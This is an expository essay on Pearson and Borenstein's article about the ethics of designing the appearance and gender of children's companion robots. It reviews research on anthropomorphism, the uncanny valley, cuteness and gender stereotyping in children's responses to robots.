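# Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein on the Ethics of Designing How Children's Companion Robots Look

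## The article, its authors and the question they asked

"Creating 'companions' for children: the ethics of designing esthetic features for robots" is an article in robot ethics by Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein. It concerns the choices designers make about the look and behavior of robots that children play with or depend on for care. The journal *AI & Society* published it online in August 2012 and in print in February 2014 (volume 29, pages 23–31). Although the article was printed in 2014, Pearson and Borenstein last consulted their online sources in June 2012 and were writing about robots from around 2010.

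In the abstract, Pearson and Borenstein ask whether robots for children should look or act humanlike, and whether such robots should be gendered, that is, have a name, voice, shape or role that leads people to treat them as male or female. Both questions are part of a broader inquiry into how much a robot's esthetic features matter and the ethical implications of choosing some over others. Pearson and Borenstein also suggest that we may learn something from this inquiry about existing human institutions and widely accepted ways of treating one another.

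One way to make sense of that last claim is that designers have to decide openly what people leave to habit among themselves. A company that gives its childcare robot a woman's voice probably does so partly because of a view about who ought to look after children. Pearson and Borenstein reason similarly in *The Intervention of Robot Caregivers and the Cultivation of Children's Capability to Play* (2011), where they remark that deciding how a robot should react to a child who kicks it would require us to examine why we accept some kinds of interaction among humans and reject others. In American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020), Pearson says that critics who are outraged at the thought of a child alone with a robot often forget the parent who is in the room but absorbed in a phone.

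At the time of the 2011 paper, Pearson worked in the philosophy and religious studies department of Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, and at the university's Institute for Ethics and Public Affairs. Borenstein worked on graduate research ethics programs at Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy in Atlanta. Before writing about robots, Pearson worked on the ethics of reproduction. The directory PhilPeople lists a 2002 dissertation in which Pearson denied that there are good arguments for an independent right to reproduce.

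This account of the article is based on its abstract, its reference list and what Borenstein later wrote about it, not the full text.

### Companions, esthetic features and anthropomorphism

In their article on children, Pearson and Borenstein count robot caregivers, playmates, assistive devices and toys as companions, which includes nearly any robot a child is likely to use. *Robotic Nudges*, by Borenstein and Arkin, uses the word more narrowly and stays fairly close to its ordinary sense of something like a friend. Its companion robots have sophisticated interactions with a person over a long time, perhaps as a friend or caregiver.

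The broad definition covers robots of the period such as AIBO, a robot dog, and Paro, a robot seal that is pleasant to touch and moves its tail and blinks when stroked. It also covers Keepon, a small yellow figure shaped roughly like two stacked balls with eyes and a nose. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, describe Keepon as a robot for playful interaction with children who have developmental disorders, and mention a two-year study of it with 25 infants and toddlers. My Keepon, a toy version with much the same design, went on sale in October 2011. The definition also includes machines with very little character, such as PlayROB, which lets children with physical disabilities handle LEGO bricks.

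The article uses "companion" broadly, so its arguments about companions need checking against the particular kind of robot before anyone applies them. A humanlike face on a robot nanny might lead a small child to expect care that the machine cannot give. It is much less clear that the same face would be a concern on a toy the child plays with only occasionally, and the question hardly arises for a device that moves bricks.

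Esthetic features (the spelling is Pearson and Borenstein's) are the chosen look and manner of a robot, including its face, body shape, voice, movement and any signs of gender. In many children's robots, these features are part of how the robot does its job, rather than decoration added after the engineering is done. KASPAR, a robot the size of a young child, has facial expressions and gestures that its makers designed to encourage children with autism to interact with other people. It could not provide this therapy without its face. How such a robot should look therefore depends partly on what it is for, so its designers can't leave that decision to the marketing department.

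Looks matter to people partly because of anthropomorphism, which Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, describe as the human tendency to see human-like shapes in the environment. In discussions of children and robots, the word generally also covers the tendency to credit a thing with human thoughts, feelings or intentions, as it does here, and this second kind is the one that raises the ethical questions. A child anthropomorphizes in the first sense by seeing two dots and a line as a face, and in the second by thinking the face is sad because nobody has played with it today.

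Even a robot without a human form can trigger the tendency. The makers of Roball, a ball-shaped robot, intended it to help young children interact, and Borenstein and Arkin note that some people find it cute. Humanlike design gives a robot a human face, body, voice or behaviour, and animal-like design gives it those of an animal, but movement that looks purposeful may be enough by itself.

### Why looks raise an ethical question

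Toy companies have an obvious commercial interest in making robots appealing, since parents buy the ones their children like. Pearson and Borenstein add that the appeal itself needs justifying. The clearest report of their point is in a later chapter by Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, who write that people can form strong emotional ties to robots and that designers can "intensify, and arguably exploit" this tendency through their aesthetic choices. They cite the article on companions for this.

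One of the argument's two premises is that someone chooses how a robot looks. Unlike a puppy's large eyes, a robot's are chosen by a designer, who could have made them smaller or left them out. Borenstein and Arkin observe that a designer can control a robot's behaviour more precisely and predictably than one human can control another's. They add that roboticists already use findings from psychology to make robots that provoke strong reactions. If a designer adds a feature because of the effect it tends to have, it seems fair to hold the designer responsible for that effect.

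The other premise is that young children are poorly equipped to judge what they can infer from a robot's looks. Borenstein and colleagues give several reasons. Children have had little experience with robots, and much of what they have learned about them comes from television, the internet and other media, so they readily credit robots with abilities the machines don't have. Their age may also limit how well they can reason about the hazards of a complicated device. Movable eyes and a human-like voice encourage them to believe that the robot is like a person, which can easily lead them to expect it to look after their welfare. A four-year-old probably can't remind herself, as an adult can, that a manufacturer chose the robot's kind face.

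This is plausible, but it is fairly weak evidence. The chapter is an overview of robots in children's healthcare, and its most detailed experiment concerns people who followed a robot's guidance in an emergency evacuation, not children reading a robot's face. The claim is also qualified by the word "arguably". A designer can intensify a child's affection for a robot without exploiting the child. If that affection helps a frightened patient through treatment, the designer may have done something good, even though a less scrupulous company would use the same means to sell upgrades. Whether a design exploits anyone seems to depend on what the attachment is used for, which one cannot tell from the robot's face.

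It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from looks. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a system that works reliably will lead people to trust it too much, even if its designers have avoided every humanlike feature. This bears on the "relative importance" of esthetic features, which the abstract mentions. A plain machine that never fails might mislead a family more than a charming one that often fails, and a designer who worried only about faces would overlook this risk.

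### The capabilities approach and the 2010 paper

Pearson and Borenstein had written about robots together before, using an ethical theory called the capabilities approach. Its founders, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, propose judging whether someone's life is going well, or whether one social arrangement is better than another, by what people are really able to do and to be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they are.

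This requires distinguishing functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in the life of a town. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Sen compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Neither is eating, so their functioning is the same in that respect, but only the person who fasts has the capability to eat. The approach gives weight to this difference because it gives weight to freedom.

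On this view, resources matter only for what a particular person can do with them. Most people can use a flight of stairs to get into a library, but a wheelchair user can't. Equal shares of goods can therefore leave people with very unequal capabilities, which is one reason the approach has attracted writers on disability.

Satisfaction isn't a reliable guide either, because people adjust their wishes to what they can get, which philosophers call the problem of adaptive preference. Nussbaum gives the example of women in developing countries who reported that their health was good while showing physical symptoms of malnourishment.

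Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she regards as central to a human life: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. For adults, the goal is generally the opportunity to function in these ways, not the functioning itself. Citizens should have a genuine chance to vote, for example, but Nussbaum would not force them to. With children she sometimes makes the functioning itself the goal, as in compulsory schooling, because a child who never learns to read will have fewer choices as an adult. Pearson and Borenstein follow her in holding that there is a special obligation to develop children's capabilities.

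In *Robot Caregivers: Harbingers of Expanded Freedom for All?* (2010), Borenstein and Pearson proposed using the capabilities approach to guide the design and use of robots that look after people. They hoped it would preserve or expand the freedom of those who receive care. They expected it to be especially valuable for people with impairments, whom robots might help to deal with their physical and social surroundings.

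Use has to be considered as well as design, because a designer can make a good outcome possible but can't guarantee it. If a robot that can lift a person out of bed lets her get up when she likes, instead of when an aide is free, she has gained some control over her environment. But if the care home then cancels the aide's visits, she may lose much of her contact with other people, even with the same robot, and affiliation is on Nussbaum's list too.

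The "all" in the title includes caregivers, whom a robot might relieve of some of their load. But the capabilities approach can also be used to argue against robots. In *Carebots and Caregivers*, Vallor (2011) draws on it, among other theories, to argue that philosophers writing on care robots had neglected the moral value of caregiving to caregivers themselves. Handing the work to a machine might deprive someone of the experience through which people develop empathy. So two parties can accept the same framework and still disagree about robots, because they disagree about which capabilities are at stake and whose. The approach helps ensure that an assessment considers everyone's interests, but it does much less to settle how to trade one person's capabilities against another's.

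There is little sign that the article on children's companions rests on the capabilities approach, even though Pearson and Borenstein have used it elsewhere. The abstract doesn't mention capabilities, and none of the 48 works in the reference list is by Sen or Nussbaum, although the list does include the 2010 paper. More than a dozen of the titles concern sex or gender, and seven refer to the uncanny valley, the supposed drop in people's liking for robots that look almost but not quite human. When Borenstein and Arkin later cited work on how the capabilities approach could inform the design of robots, they chose two other papers by Pearson and Borenstein, on children's play and on children's emotional development. The article may still draw on the approach through the 2010 paper, but on this evidence, rejecting Sen and Nussbaum's theory is no reason to dismiss the article.

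According to the publication list on Old Dominion University's page *Yvette Pearson*, Pearson and Borenstein first wrote together about conflicts of interest between universities and industry, and turned to robot caregivers in 2010. They then wrote a chapter on robot care across the human lifespan, followed by the papers on play and emotional development and, in 2016, a chapter on robots among ageing populations. The article on companions is the only one of these whose title refers to the robot's appearance.

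## How humanlike and animal-like looks affect children

Pearson and Borenstein ask in the abstract of their 2014 article whether a child's robot should look or act human, but they don't answer the question there. The most relevant ideas in the works they cite are the uncanny valley and the view that a robot's looks should suit its task. Pearson and Borenstein don't necessarily accept these ideas, and most research on the uncanny valley concerns adults, so both ideas need testing against what children say and do.

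Designers can also choose how human a robot looks separately from how human it acts. For example, a robot with a lifelike face might only blink, while a plain box on wheels might take turns in a game and apologise for its mistakes.

### The uncanny valley and the fit between looks and task

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people like a robot more as it looks more human, until it looks almost but not quite human. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the likeness is close to perfect. Mori suggested that the drop is steeper for things that move, which would make it a bigger problem for a robot than for a doll.

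Brink, Gray and Wellman point out in *Creepiness Creeps In* that for an uncanny valley to exist, very humanlike robots have to seem creepier than even somewhat creepy machine-like ones, so finding one humanlike robot that people dislike isn't enough. It is also unclear where the valley begins. *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism* gives the example of real human eyes in a fake face, where the trouble may come from a mismatch between features. Mitchell and colleagues, whom Pearson and Borenstein cite, traced an uncanny valley to a face and a voice that differed in how human they seemed. If mismatch is the cause, a designer has to consider how a robot will sound and move when deciding how human it should look.

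The effect has two main explanations, which lead to different predictions about children. One is that people have an inborn drive to avoid illness and an almost-human face looks like a sick one, so even the youngest children should feel uneasy. The other is that people learn to expect machines not to think or feel, and a very humanlike robot violates this expectation. Children should then feel uneasy only once they have learned what machines are like.

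In a 2003 paper that Pearson and Borenstein cite, Goetz, Kiesler and Powers propose that people will cooperate better with a robot whose appearance and behaviour suit its job. On this view, how human a robot should look depends on its task. A face is necessary for the therapy robot KASPAR but not for a machine that moves bricks. The principle is less helpful for a playmate, whose task is largely to please the child, because suiting the task then means little more than making the robot appealing. Designers can't choose a robot nanny's looks by appeal alone, because it works well only if the child has a fair idea of what it can and can't do.

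### What children make of humanlike robots

Woods, Dautenhahn and Schulz (2004), in *The Design Space of Robots*, showed pictures of 40 robots to 159 children aged 9 to 11 at four schools in Hertfordshire, England. Each child rated five robots for traits such as friendliness, aggressiveness and bossiness, so about 20 children rated each robot. On a combined scale, where higher scores meant friendlier and zero was roughly average, robots that the children saw as part human and part machine scored 0.71, while those they saw as wholly humanlike scored −0.39. Woods and colleagues took this as support for the uncanny valley and advised designers not to make children's robots look completely human.

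The evidence is rather weak for such firm advice. Wholly machine-like robots scored −0.31, almost as low as the humanlike ones, and the overall effect of appearance narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Woods and colleagues call the humanlike robots the most aggressive in one passage and the machine-like robots the most aggressive in another. The friendly robots also tended to be bright and cartoonish with exaggerated eyes, while the unfriendly ones were realistic and grey, brown or black, so the children may have been reacting to color or style. Some children already knew some of the robots, for instance from *Robot Wars*, a television show in which machines fight.

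Later writers disagree about what the ratings showed. *Children with and without reading difficulty value robot reading companions* cites ratings by Woods, with the same numbers of children and pictures, as evidence that children see humanoid and animal-like robots favourably.

The children's answers about what the robots could do were much clearer. Of those who rated one humanlike robot, 90% thought it would understand them if they talked to it, while 90% of those who rated one machine-like robot thought it would not. Of those who rated another humanlike robot, 86% thought it had feelings. Borenstein's later chapter held that humanlike features lead children to expect too much of a robot, and these answers provide some of the evidence from children that the chapter lacked. A human shape seems to raise children's expectations even when it doesn't make them like the robot more.

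Brink and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 240 people aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum in Michigan. They used KASPAR as both the humanlike and the machine-like robot. One group watched a 16-second video of it moving its head, filmed from the front with its face visible, while the other saw the same movement from behind, where only wiring and electronics showed. Nearly all the participants then watched Nao, a commercial robot with a simplified human form. Interviewers asked whether each robot was nice or creepy and whether it made the child feel weird or happy. The researchers subtracted each child's score for Nao from the score for KASPAR to allow for differences in how children use such scales.

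Before about age 9, there was no statistically detectable tendency for children to find KASPAR's face creepier than its wiring. The standardised effect of seeing the face was 0.18 at age 9 and rose to 0.55 at 16. Nine probably isn't a sharp turning point, because the analysis assumed a steady change with age and the estimated effect at age 8 was already 0.13. A larger study might well have detected the difference at a younger age.

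To check that three-year-olds know what "creepy" means, Brink and colleagues showed 20 other children of about that age an ordinary toy beside a strange one, and 95% picked the strange one as creepy. The study's results therefore count against an inborn aversion, at least to this robot.

The study also found that younger children who believed a robot had thoughts and feelings tended to find it less creepy. This link faded by about age 10, and earlier research found that adults were more unnerved by robots that seemed more capable of feeling. This pattern fits the explanation based on learned expectations, but the link in younger children is only a correlation. Children may think a robot has a mind because they already like it.

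In *Hi, Robot*, a popular account of the experiment, Wellman and Brink (2017) suggest that designers might make robots for young children look more human or seem to have minds, but avoid making robots for older children more humanlike. The advice about older children follows fairly directly from the results, but the advice about younger ones doesn't, because KASPAR's face didn't trouble them but didn't attract them either. Children of every age found Nao the least creepy robot, and it has a humanlike outline but nothing like a realistic human face. A young child's ease with a humanlike robot also isn't evidence that she understands what it is, which matters if the robot is supposed to look after her.

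Other studies suggest that the uncanny valley appears at a younger age. *Understanding the Uncanny* mentions signs of one in infants, but cautions that the evidence is based only on where babies looked and covers very few figures. *Children's Responding to Humanlike Agents Reflects an Uncanny Valley* reports one in children, as its title states. The studies may disagree partly because they treat human likeness as a single quantity. A robot can be humanlike in its face, limbs, speech or behaviour, and Brink and colleagues say they don't know which of these children find creepy, or at what age.

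In *From non-human to human*, Krumhuber, Kappas and colleagues compared 35 children, aged about 10 on average, with 40 young adults. Both groups saw four characters on a screen: a blob, a cat, a cartoon person and a realistic human. They rated how likeable, trustworthy, intelligent and engaging each was, how far it had a mind of its own, and whether it could feel anger or shame. The adults attributed a mind and shame mainly to the cartoon person and the realistic human. The children clearly distinguished only the blob from the realistic human, and the blob was their favourite. They also rated the blob as more trustworthy, more intelligent and more likely to have a mind than the adults did.

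This complicates the case for avoiding humanlike design. A designer might leave off the human face so that children don't mistake the machine for a person, and find that they think it has a mind anyway. The Hertfordshire children did think machine-looking robots lacked understanding, so plain looks probably make some difference. But a blob differs from a plain machine, and this one may have moved in a fairly human way, because Krumhuber and colleagues built all four characters from the same two-legged template in an animation program. The children also never met any of these characters as physical robots.

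### Animal-like robots and cuteness

Pearson and Borenstein may discuss animal-like robots in the 2014 article, but the questions listed in its abstract don't cover them. Its reference list includes a comparison of robotic and living dogs in nursing homes and a paper by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh on humans, animals and robots. Pearson and Borenstein's paper on play is more useful here because it discusses a 2006 study by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues in which preschool children met the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog.

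The children reported similar beliefs about the two dogs, but they behaved more nicely towards AIBO and were more likely to mistreat the stuffed dog. Pearson and Borenstein suggest as a working hypothesis that the children thought the robot deserved some respect. They add that the children may only have been more afraid of it, and that there isn't enough data for a definite conclusion.

If the children respected AIBO, playing with it might be practice in treating others well, whereas frightened children may have learned only to be careful around AIBO. They might also have been careful because it looked expensive. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a later study, in which 76% of children granted moral standing to AIBO and 86% to a living dog. The questions included whether it would be all right to throw AIBO away or destroy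 it, and a child could object simply because that would be wasteful.

The 2006 comparison can't show much about animal-like looks, since both toys looked like dogs. The more obvious difference between them is that AIBO moved and responded. An animal shape may still help children understand a robot's responses, because they have some idea of how animals react. Pearson and Borenstein observe that dogs and cats growl at, scratch or bite people who mistreat them, and they want a robot to be able to send the same message harmlessly. Shelly, a robot tortoise featured in American Scientist, does roughly this by retreating into its shell for a while if a child hits it too hard.

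*Calm beats cute* reports that earlier studies associate robots that resemble soft, familiar animals with greater warmth and approachability, especially among children. Cuteness may account for some of this. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz used the term "baby schema" for the features that make infants appealing, such as a large head, big eyes and chubby cheeks, and many young animals have them too.

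In *The 'Aww' Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) had 156 people rate 251 robots for cuteness and for the emotions they aroused. Another 152 people rated how much they wanted to look after each robot. Cuter robots aroused more positive emotion and a stronger urge to care for them. Nao, a humanoid robot, was among the cutest, so a robot doesn't need to look like an animal to have this effect. The researchers warn that a company could use this response to manipulate people. Their participants were in their thirties on average, and children may respond differently.

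In *The Prevalence and Potential Problem of Cuteness in Zoomorphic Robots* (2025), Voysey and colleagues raise a concern specific to animal-like robots. They compare the baby-like features of robot dogs with those of real breeds and urge designers to consider animal welfare as well as the product's appeal. A robot puppy that shows no distress when squeezed might, for example, teach a child to be too rough with a real one.

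In *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025), the same researchers held separate workshops with 24 children aged 8 to 11 and with 11 educators from a Scottish animal charity. Both groups tried the robots Qoobo, a furry cushion with a tail and no head, and MiRo, which has a head, eyes and ears. They then designed a robot for teaching children about pets. The workshops showed that it was important for the robot to look and feel natural and furry, and to use its face as well as its tail to signal how an animal feels. Matching looks to task is useful advice here, because a child could enjoy stroking Qoobo and still learn little from it about reading an animal's expression.

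### Liking, trust and attachment

Most of these experiments measured liking, or something close to it, such as how friendly or creepy a robot seemed. Liking a robot is different from trusting it. A child might adore a robot seal without believing anything it tells her, or rely on a homework machine she doesn't like. Attachment, or a lasting emotional bond, differs from both, and researchers can't measure it by showing a child a picture or a 16-second video.

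In *Design Activity for Robot Faces*, Oliva, Knight and colleagues (2025) had 37 schoolchildren draw a robot face. They animated each drawing on a screen attached to a robot arm and compared it with a generic blue face on the same arm. The children rated the robot as more socially intelligent when it displayed the face they had drawn. But the experiment didn't include a face drawn by another child, so the researchers can't tell whether the children liked how the drawings looked or were pleased to see their own work animated. If pride was the reason, letting children help with the design might matter more than making the robot look human.

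Kahn and colleagues had 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot with a head, two eyes and two arms on a wheeled base. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet while it said that this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark. In interviews afterwards, most children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could offer comfort, and that they could trust it with secrets. The 15-year-olds attributed mental, social and moral qualities to it less than the younger children did, but more than half still did so.

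The study doesn't show that Robovie's humanlike form led to these answers, because it didn't compare Robovie with a robot that behaved the same way but looked different. A hidden person also controlled Robovie, partly so that it could do things autonomous robots couldn't do at the time. The children might have responded similarly to a less humanlike robot that, like Robovie, used their names, asked for help and apologised for its mistakes.

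A review of 86 articles and conference papers published between 2000 and 2017 likewise found that children felt closer to robots that were responsive and interacted with them emotionally, and that the robot's role also made a difference. Findings on whether a robot's features predicted trust were inconsistent, as are those on cuteness. Perugia and colleagues cite one experiment in which babyish features made robots seem more trustworthy and another in which they made no difference. More recently, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, in *The Minds That Matter*, concluded that a robot's mental capacities affect children's social judgments of it and their willingness to learn from it. How a robot acts therefore seems to matter more for closeness than whether it has a human face, but the evidence doesn't support a simple rule about how looks affect trust.

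Very little of this evidence concerns attachment. Pearson and Borenstein caution that findings from controlled settings may not hold over months and years of use, and that the roboticists who run many of these studies may be too enthusiastic about the technology. Perugia and colleagues cite a study in which cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot but didn't lead them to accept it. A child might likewise choose a robot for its big eyes and lose interest within a week, or grow fond of one that looked odd at first. To learn how looks affect attachment, researchers would have to give children robots that behave alike but look different, and follow the children for much longer than 15 minutes. The two-year study of Keepon lasted long enough, but it looked at only one design, so researchers can't tell from it how much the robot's looks contributed.

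## Whether robots for children should be gendered

In their abstract, Pearson and Borenstein also ask whether children's robots should be gendered, but they don't give their answer there either. Their reference list includes experiments on how adults respond to robots with male and female voices, an article on "robo-sexism" in Japan, and a study of how models who break with gender stereotypes affect children's play. So they seem to have looked at both stereotyping and the practical effects of a robot's gender.

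### How a robot comes to seem male or female

A name is the plainest cue to a robot's gender, but its voice, color, hair, shoulders or way of moving can also suggest one. Even a handshake may be enough. Orefice and colleagues programmed a robot to reproduce the handshakes of men and women, and the 36 people who shook its hand could tell the two apart. Widder (2022) reviewed this study and 45 others in *Gender and Robots* and concluded that people see robots as male by default. In another of the studies, 144 undergraduates judged a robot that wore pink earmuffs, a man's hat or nothing. They saw it as female with the earmuffs and male with the hat. They also saw it as male, though less strongly, when it wore nothing. Widder cautions that this last result may show only that this particular robot looks male.

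Behavior matters too. MIT Media Lab's *Robots, gender and the design of relational technology* predicts that children will probably treat a robot as a girl if it acts like a stereotypical girl, even if nobody has called it one.

People can also see the same robot as having different genders. SoftBank Robotics describes Pepper, its childlike humanoid, as gender neutral. But in Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020), Andra Keay, who runs the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, reports that Americans tend to see Pepper as a female helper, while Asians tend to see it as a boy, probably because of the comic-book robot Astro Boy. This is Keay's impression, not an experimental result, although the historian of science Schiebinger (2019) also expects people in Japan to perceive Pepper differently from people in Kenya or Iceland.

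Children seem to start seeing robots as male early. *Children's yes bias and preferences toward others* (Okanda, 2023) describes an experiment in Japan in which children aged 3, 5 and 7 said whether each of several objects was a boy or a girl. The objects included two humanoid robots, a robot dog, and an artificial sunflower, snail and banana. Across this and a later online study, children began to call the robots boys at about age four. Pink coloring or clothes removed this tendency but didn't lead children to call the robots girls.

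This may not show much about robots in particular, because the children also tended to call most of the other objects boys, apart from those with features they associated with girls, such as the flower. Children of that age may just answer "boy" about a thing when they have to choose between two options. Palmitesta, Bracci and colleagues (2024), in *Design a Robot That Is Able to…*, allowed a third answer. They had 60 pupils aged 11 to 13 in Siena, Italy, draw a robot for shovelling snow or decorating a house. Few pupils made their robot female, whichever the task. Of the 60, 27 said their robot was male, 27 said it was neither male nor female, and six, all girls, said it was female. In the oldest class, 12 of the 15 pupils drew a robot without a gender. That is a single class at one school, but it suggests that children can think of a robot as neither male nor female when given the option.

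### Why designers do it

Familiarity is one reason. People may find a robot easier to accept when it fits a role they already know.

 

*Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* is about motivation at tasks, not play, and warns that gendering robots may entrench harmful stereotypes and make people less willing to accept robots that depart from them. A company might want to satisfy preferences like those found in an experiment in Widder's review, where 84 men and 79 women preferred a healthcare robot that seemed female and a security robot that seemed male.

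A company might also gender a robot to make it more persuasive. Pearson and Borenstein cite a 2009 experiment in which Siegel, Breazeal and Norton found that men were more likely to donate money to a robot with female cues, and that people generally found a robot of the opposite gender more credible. They also cite Carpenter and colleagues, whose participants mentioned a very humanlike robot's "pretty" and "comforting" qualities when explaining why they would rather have it at home than a more mechanical one. A company could try to use such effects on children, but it couldn't simply rely on the findings from adults. According to Widder, one study found that younger children preferred a robot of their own gender, while older children and adults had no such preference.

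Keay adds that most robot makers have no financial incentive to remove gender from their products and are under pressure to exploit it. But Keay cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American adults favored boys playing with toys associated with girls, and 76% favored girls playing with toys associated with boys, so there may be a market for gender-neutral robots.

Matching a robot's gender to its job may not work very well. One experiment in Widder's review suggests that people may be more willing to learn from a robot whose gender doesn't match the subject's gender stereotype. Grassini et al. (2026) found that people considered masculine-looking robots more suitable for masculine tasks, but that a robot's looks didn't affect how suitable it seemed for feminine tasks. If that holds for childcare, a feminine body would do little to make a robot nanny more acceptable.

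Recent research doesn't point to one gender that all children want robots to have. In *Gender and diagnostic differences in children's preferences for social robot design*, Benedicto Rodríguez, Zorrilla-Muñoz and colleagues (2026) asked 43 autistic and neurotypical children aged 3 to 15 whether they would like a robot to be a boy, a girl, both or neither. The answers differed between the groups more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.0054), but only three of the children were autistic girls, and parents could help with the questionnaire.

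### Whether gendered robots teach stereotypes

The main argument against gendered robots is that children may learn from them what men and women are supposed to do. This worry is reasonable because a child could get a robot playmate while still forming these ideas. Landvogt and Lenhart (2026), in *Gender stereotypes in preschool*, studied 104 German and Austrian children aged 3 to 6 and found that the older ones gave more stereotypical answers.

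Song-Nichols and Young (2020), in *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, tested the argument with 45 children aged 6 to 8. Each child watched a cartoon, roughly 90 seconds long, about three female robots. For 21 children, the robots were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with interests such as knitting and traits such as gentleness. The other 24 saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with interests such as fixing cars and traits such as bravery or strength. Before and after the cartoon, the children answered 36 questions about who should do various jobs and activities. They could choose "only men", "only women" or "both", with similar options when the questions were about boys and girls or male and female robots.

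The share of stereotyped answers rose from 46% to 52% among children who saw the stereotyped robots and fell from 46% to 41% among those who saw the other robots. Each change amounts to about two answers out of 36. The difference between the groups remained when Song-Nichols and Young left out the questions about robots, and also when they left out the jobs and activities the children had just seen. So the children seem to have applied what they saw to people, and to jobs and activities the cartoon hadn't shown.

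The experiment gives only limited support to the argument against gendered robots. The children never met a robot, and Song-Nichols and Young acknowledge that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. They tested the children straight after the cartoon, so the change may not have lasted. No group watched a neutral cartoon, so it is hard to tell how much of each group's change was due to the robots. A child might spend years with a companion robot, and a small effect could grow with repetition, but nobody has shown that it does.

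If the effect is real, it also gives designers a reason to make some gendered robots. A female robot that builds things might weaken a stereotype that a genderless robot would leave unchanged. The objection then applies to particular combinations of gender and role. A designer would also have to consider a company's whole range of robots, because a female nurse robot does little to teach a child that nurses are women if the child also meets a male one.

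Okanda found that children under seven called robots boys but didn't group them with boys or apply gender stereotypes to them, while adults tended to pick a man and the larger robot as strong or clever. Young children may therefore bring fewer stereotypes to a robot than their parents do. But they could still pick up stereotypes from a robot whose makers tell them that it is female and loves cleaning.

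### Whether a gendered robot deceives

In Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016), the roboticist Alan Winfield objects to gendered robots whether or not they teach children anything about men and women. He starts from one of the five principles of robotics named after the EPSRC, a British research council, which he helped draft. It forbids designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and requires that a robot's machine nature be transparent. Winfield argues that a robot can't have a gender in any meaningful sense, so a designer who gives it the signs of one can only be trying to deceive people.

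The drafters had children, elderly people and disabled people in mind as vulnerable users, and were also concerned about robots that seem to care. Winfield thinks everyone is vulnerable to gender cues, because people react to them involuntarily. Making it obvious that a robot is a machine doesn't solve the problem, since people still react to a female body shape. Winfield also worries that sexualised robots will deepen the objectification of women and girls, and would accept humanlike robots only if they had humanlike intelligence and were androgynous.

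The claim that deception is the only possible motive seems too strong. A child can call a doll "she" without believing that it is a girl, and the maker of a female construction robot may want to change what children think about women rather than deceive them about the robot. The principle also concerns exploitation. A storytelling robot with a girl's name might not mislead or exploit anyone, but a robot that used a girl's voice to talk children into buying things would be objectionable even if every child knew it was a machine.

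Some philosophers also dispute the premise that a robot can't really be male or female. Those who follow Judith Butler deny that sex is simply a fact about the body. In daily life, people judge whether someone is male or female by how that person looks, talks and acts, not by their chromosomes. If being female consists in being recognised and treated as female, then a robot that people recognise and treat that way is female in the same sense that a woman is.

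On another account, sex depends on having a body that others would recognise as sexed. Being unable to reproduce wouldn't prevent a robot from having a sex, since infants and infertile adults have one, but most children's robots have no relevant anatomy. A critic might reply that sex depends on a person's own sense of being male or female, which robots lack. That would awkwardly imply that newborn babies may have no sex.

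These accounts are controversial, and they give a toy company only a partial defense. If a robot really is female, its maker doesn't deceive children by presenting it as female, but may still manipulate them by choosing its sex to influence their behavior.

### What a designer can do about neutrality

Winfield thinks designers should leave out gender cues. Keay shares Winfield's concerns but replies that this isn't enough, because people tend to treat a robot without female features as male. Adults do something similar with software. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) report in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that users often assign a gender to systems such as ChatGPT even without explicit cues in the design. If sex depends on how others treat someone, a robot that every child in a nursery treats as a boy would be male, whatever its designer intended.

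Keay's example of a better design is Relay, a delivery robot used in hotels. Its maker, Savioke, chose a neutral name and had it beep instead of speaking, partly because early tests showed that people expected a talking robot to be more capable. Beeping is sensible for a delivery robot, but a robot that reads to children or helps them practise conversation has to talk. Its designer could look for a voice that children don't readily classify as male or female, and should be especially careful about the body, because the company can change a voice or a name later but can't easily reshape robots it has already sold.

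Saying that the robot is neither a boy nor a girl may work better than leaving its gender unstated. Song-Nichols and Young describe an earlier study in which children watched less than three minutes of a television series about an android that chooses to be neither male nor female. Afterwards, the children gave fewer stereotyped answers about jobs and activities. A designer can also ask children how they see the robot and offer "neither" as an answer, a test Widder recommends to researchers. If many children still call the robot "he", it seems harsh to blame a designer who took these steps, but less harsh if the company then gives the robot only jobs that fit the stereotype.

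### Care work and the wider question

Pearson and Borenstein suggest that we may learn something about existing institutions from choices about robots' gender. Childcare can illustrate this, though the example may not be theirs. They do cite a paper by Jennifer Parks on women's care work and whether robots should replace the human touch.

Suppose a company finds that parents prefer a robot nanny with a woman's voice, but refuses to provide one because the preference rests on a harmful stereotype. The same reasoning seems to count against a nursery that avoids hiring men because parents are uneasy about them. It may also count against a family that assumes the mother will give up work. A mother may want to stay at home, though, whereas a robot has no wishes and the company can choose any voice. This is a reason to ask more of the company than of the mother, but it hardly excuses the nursery,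 which is turning away people who want the job.

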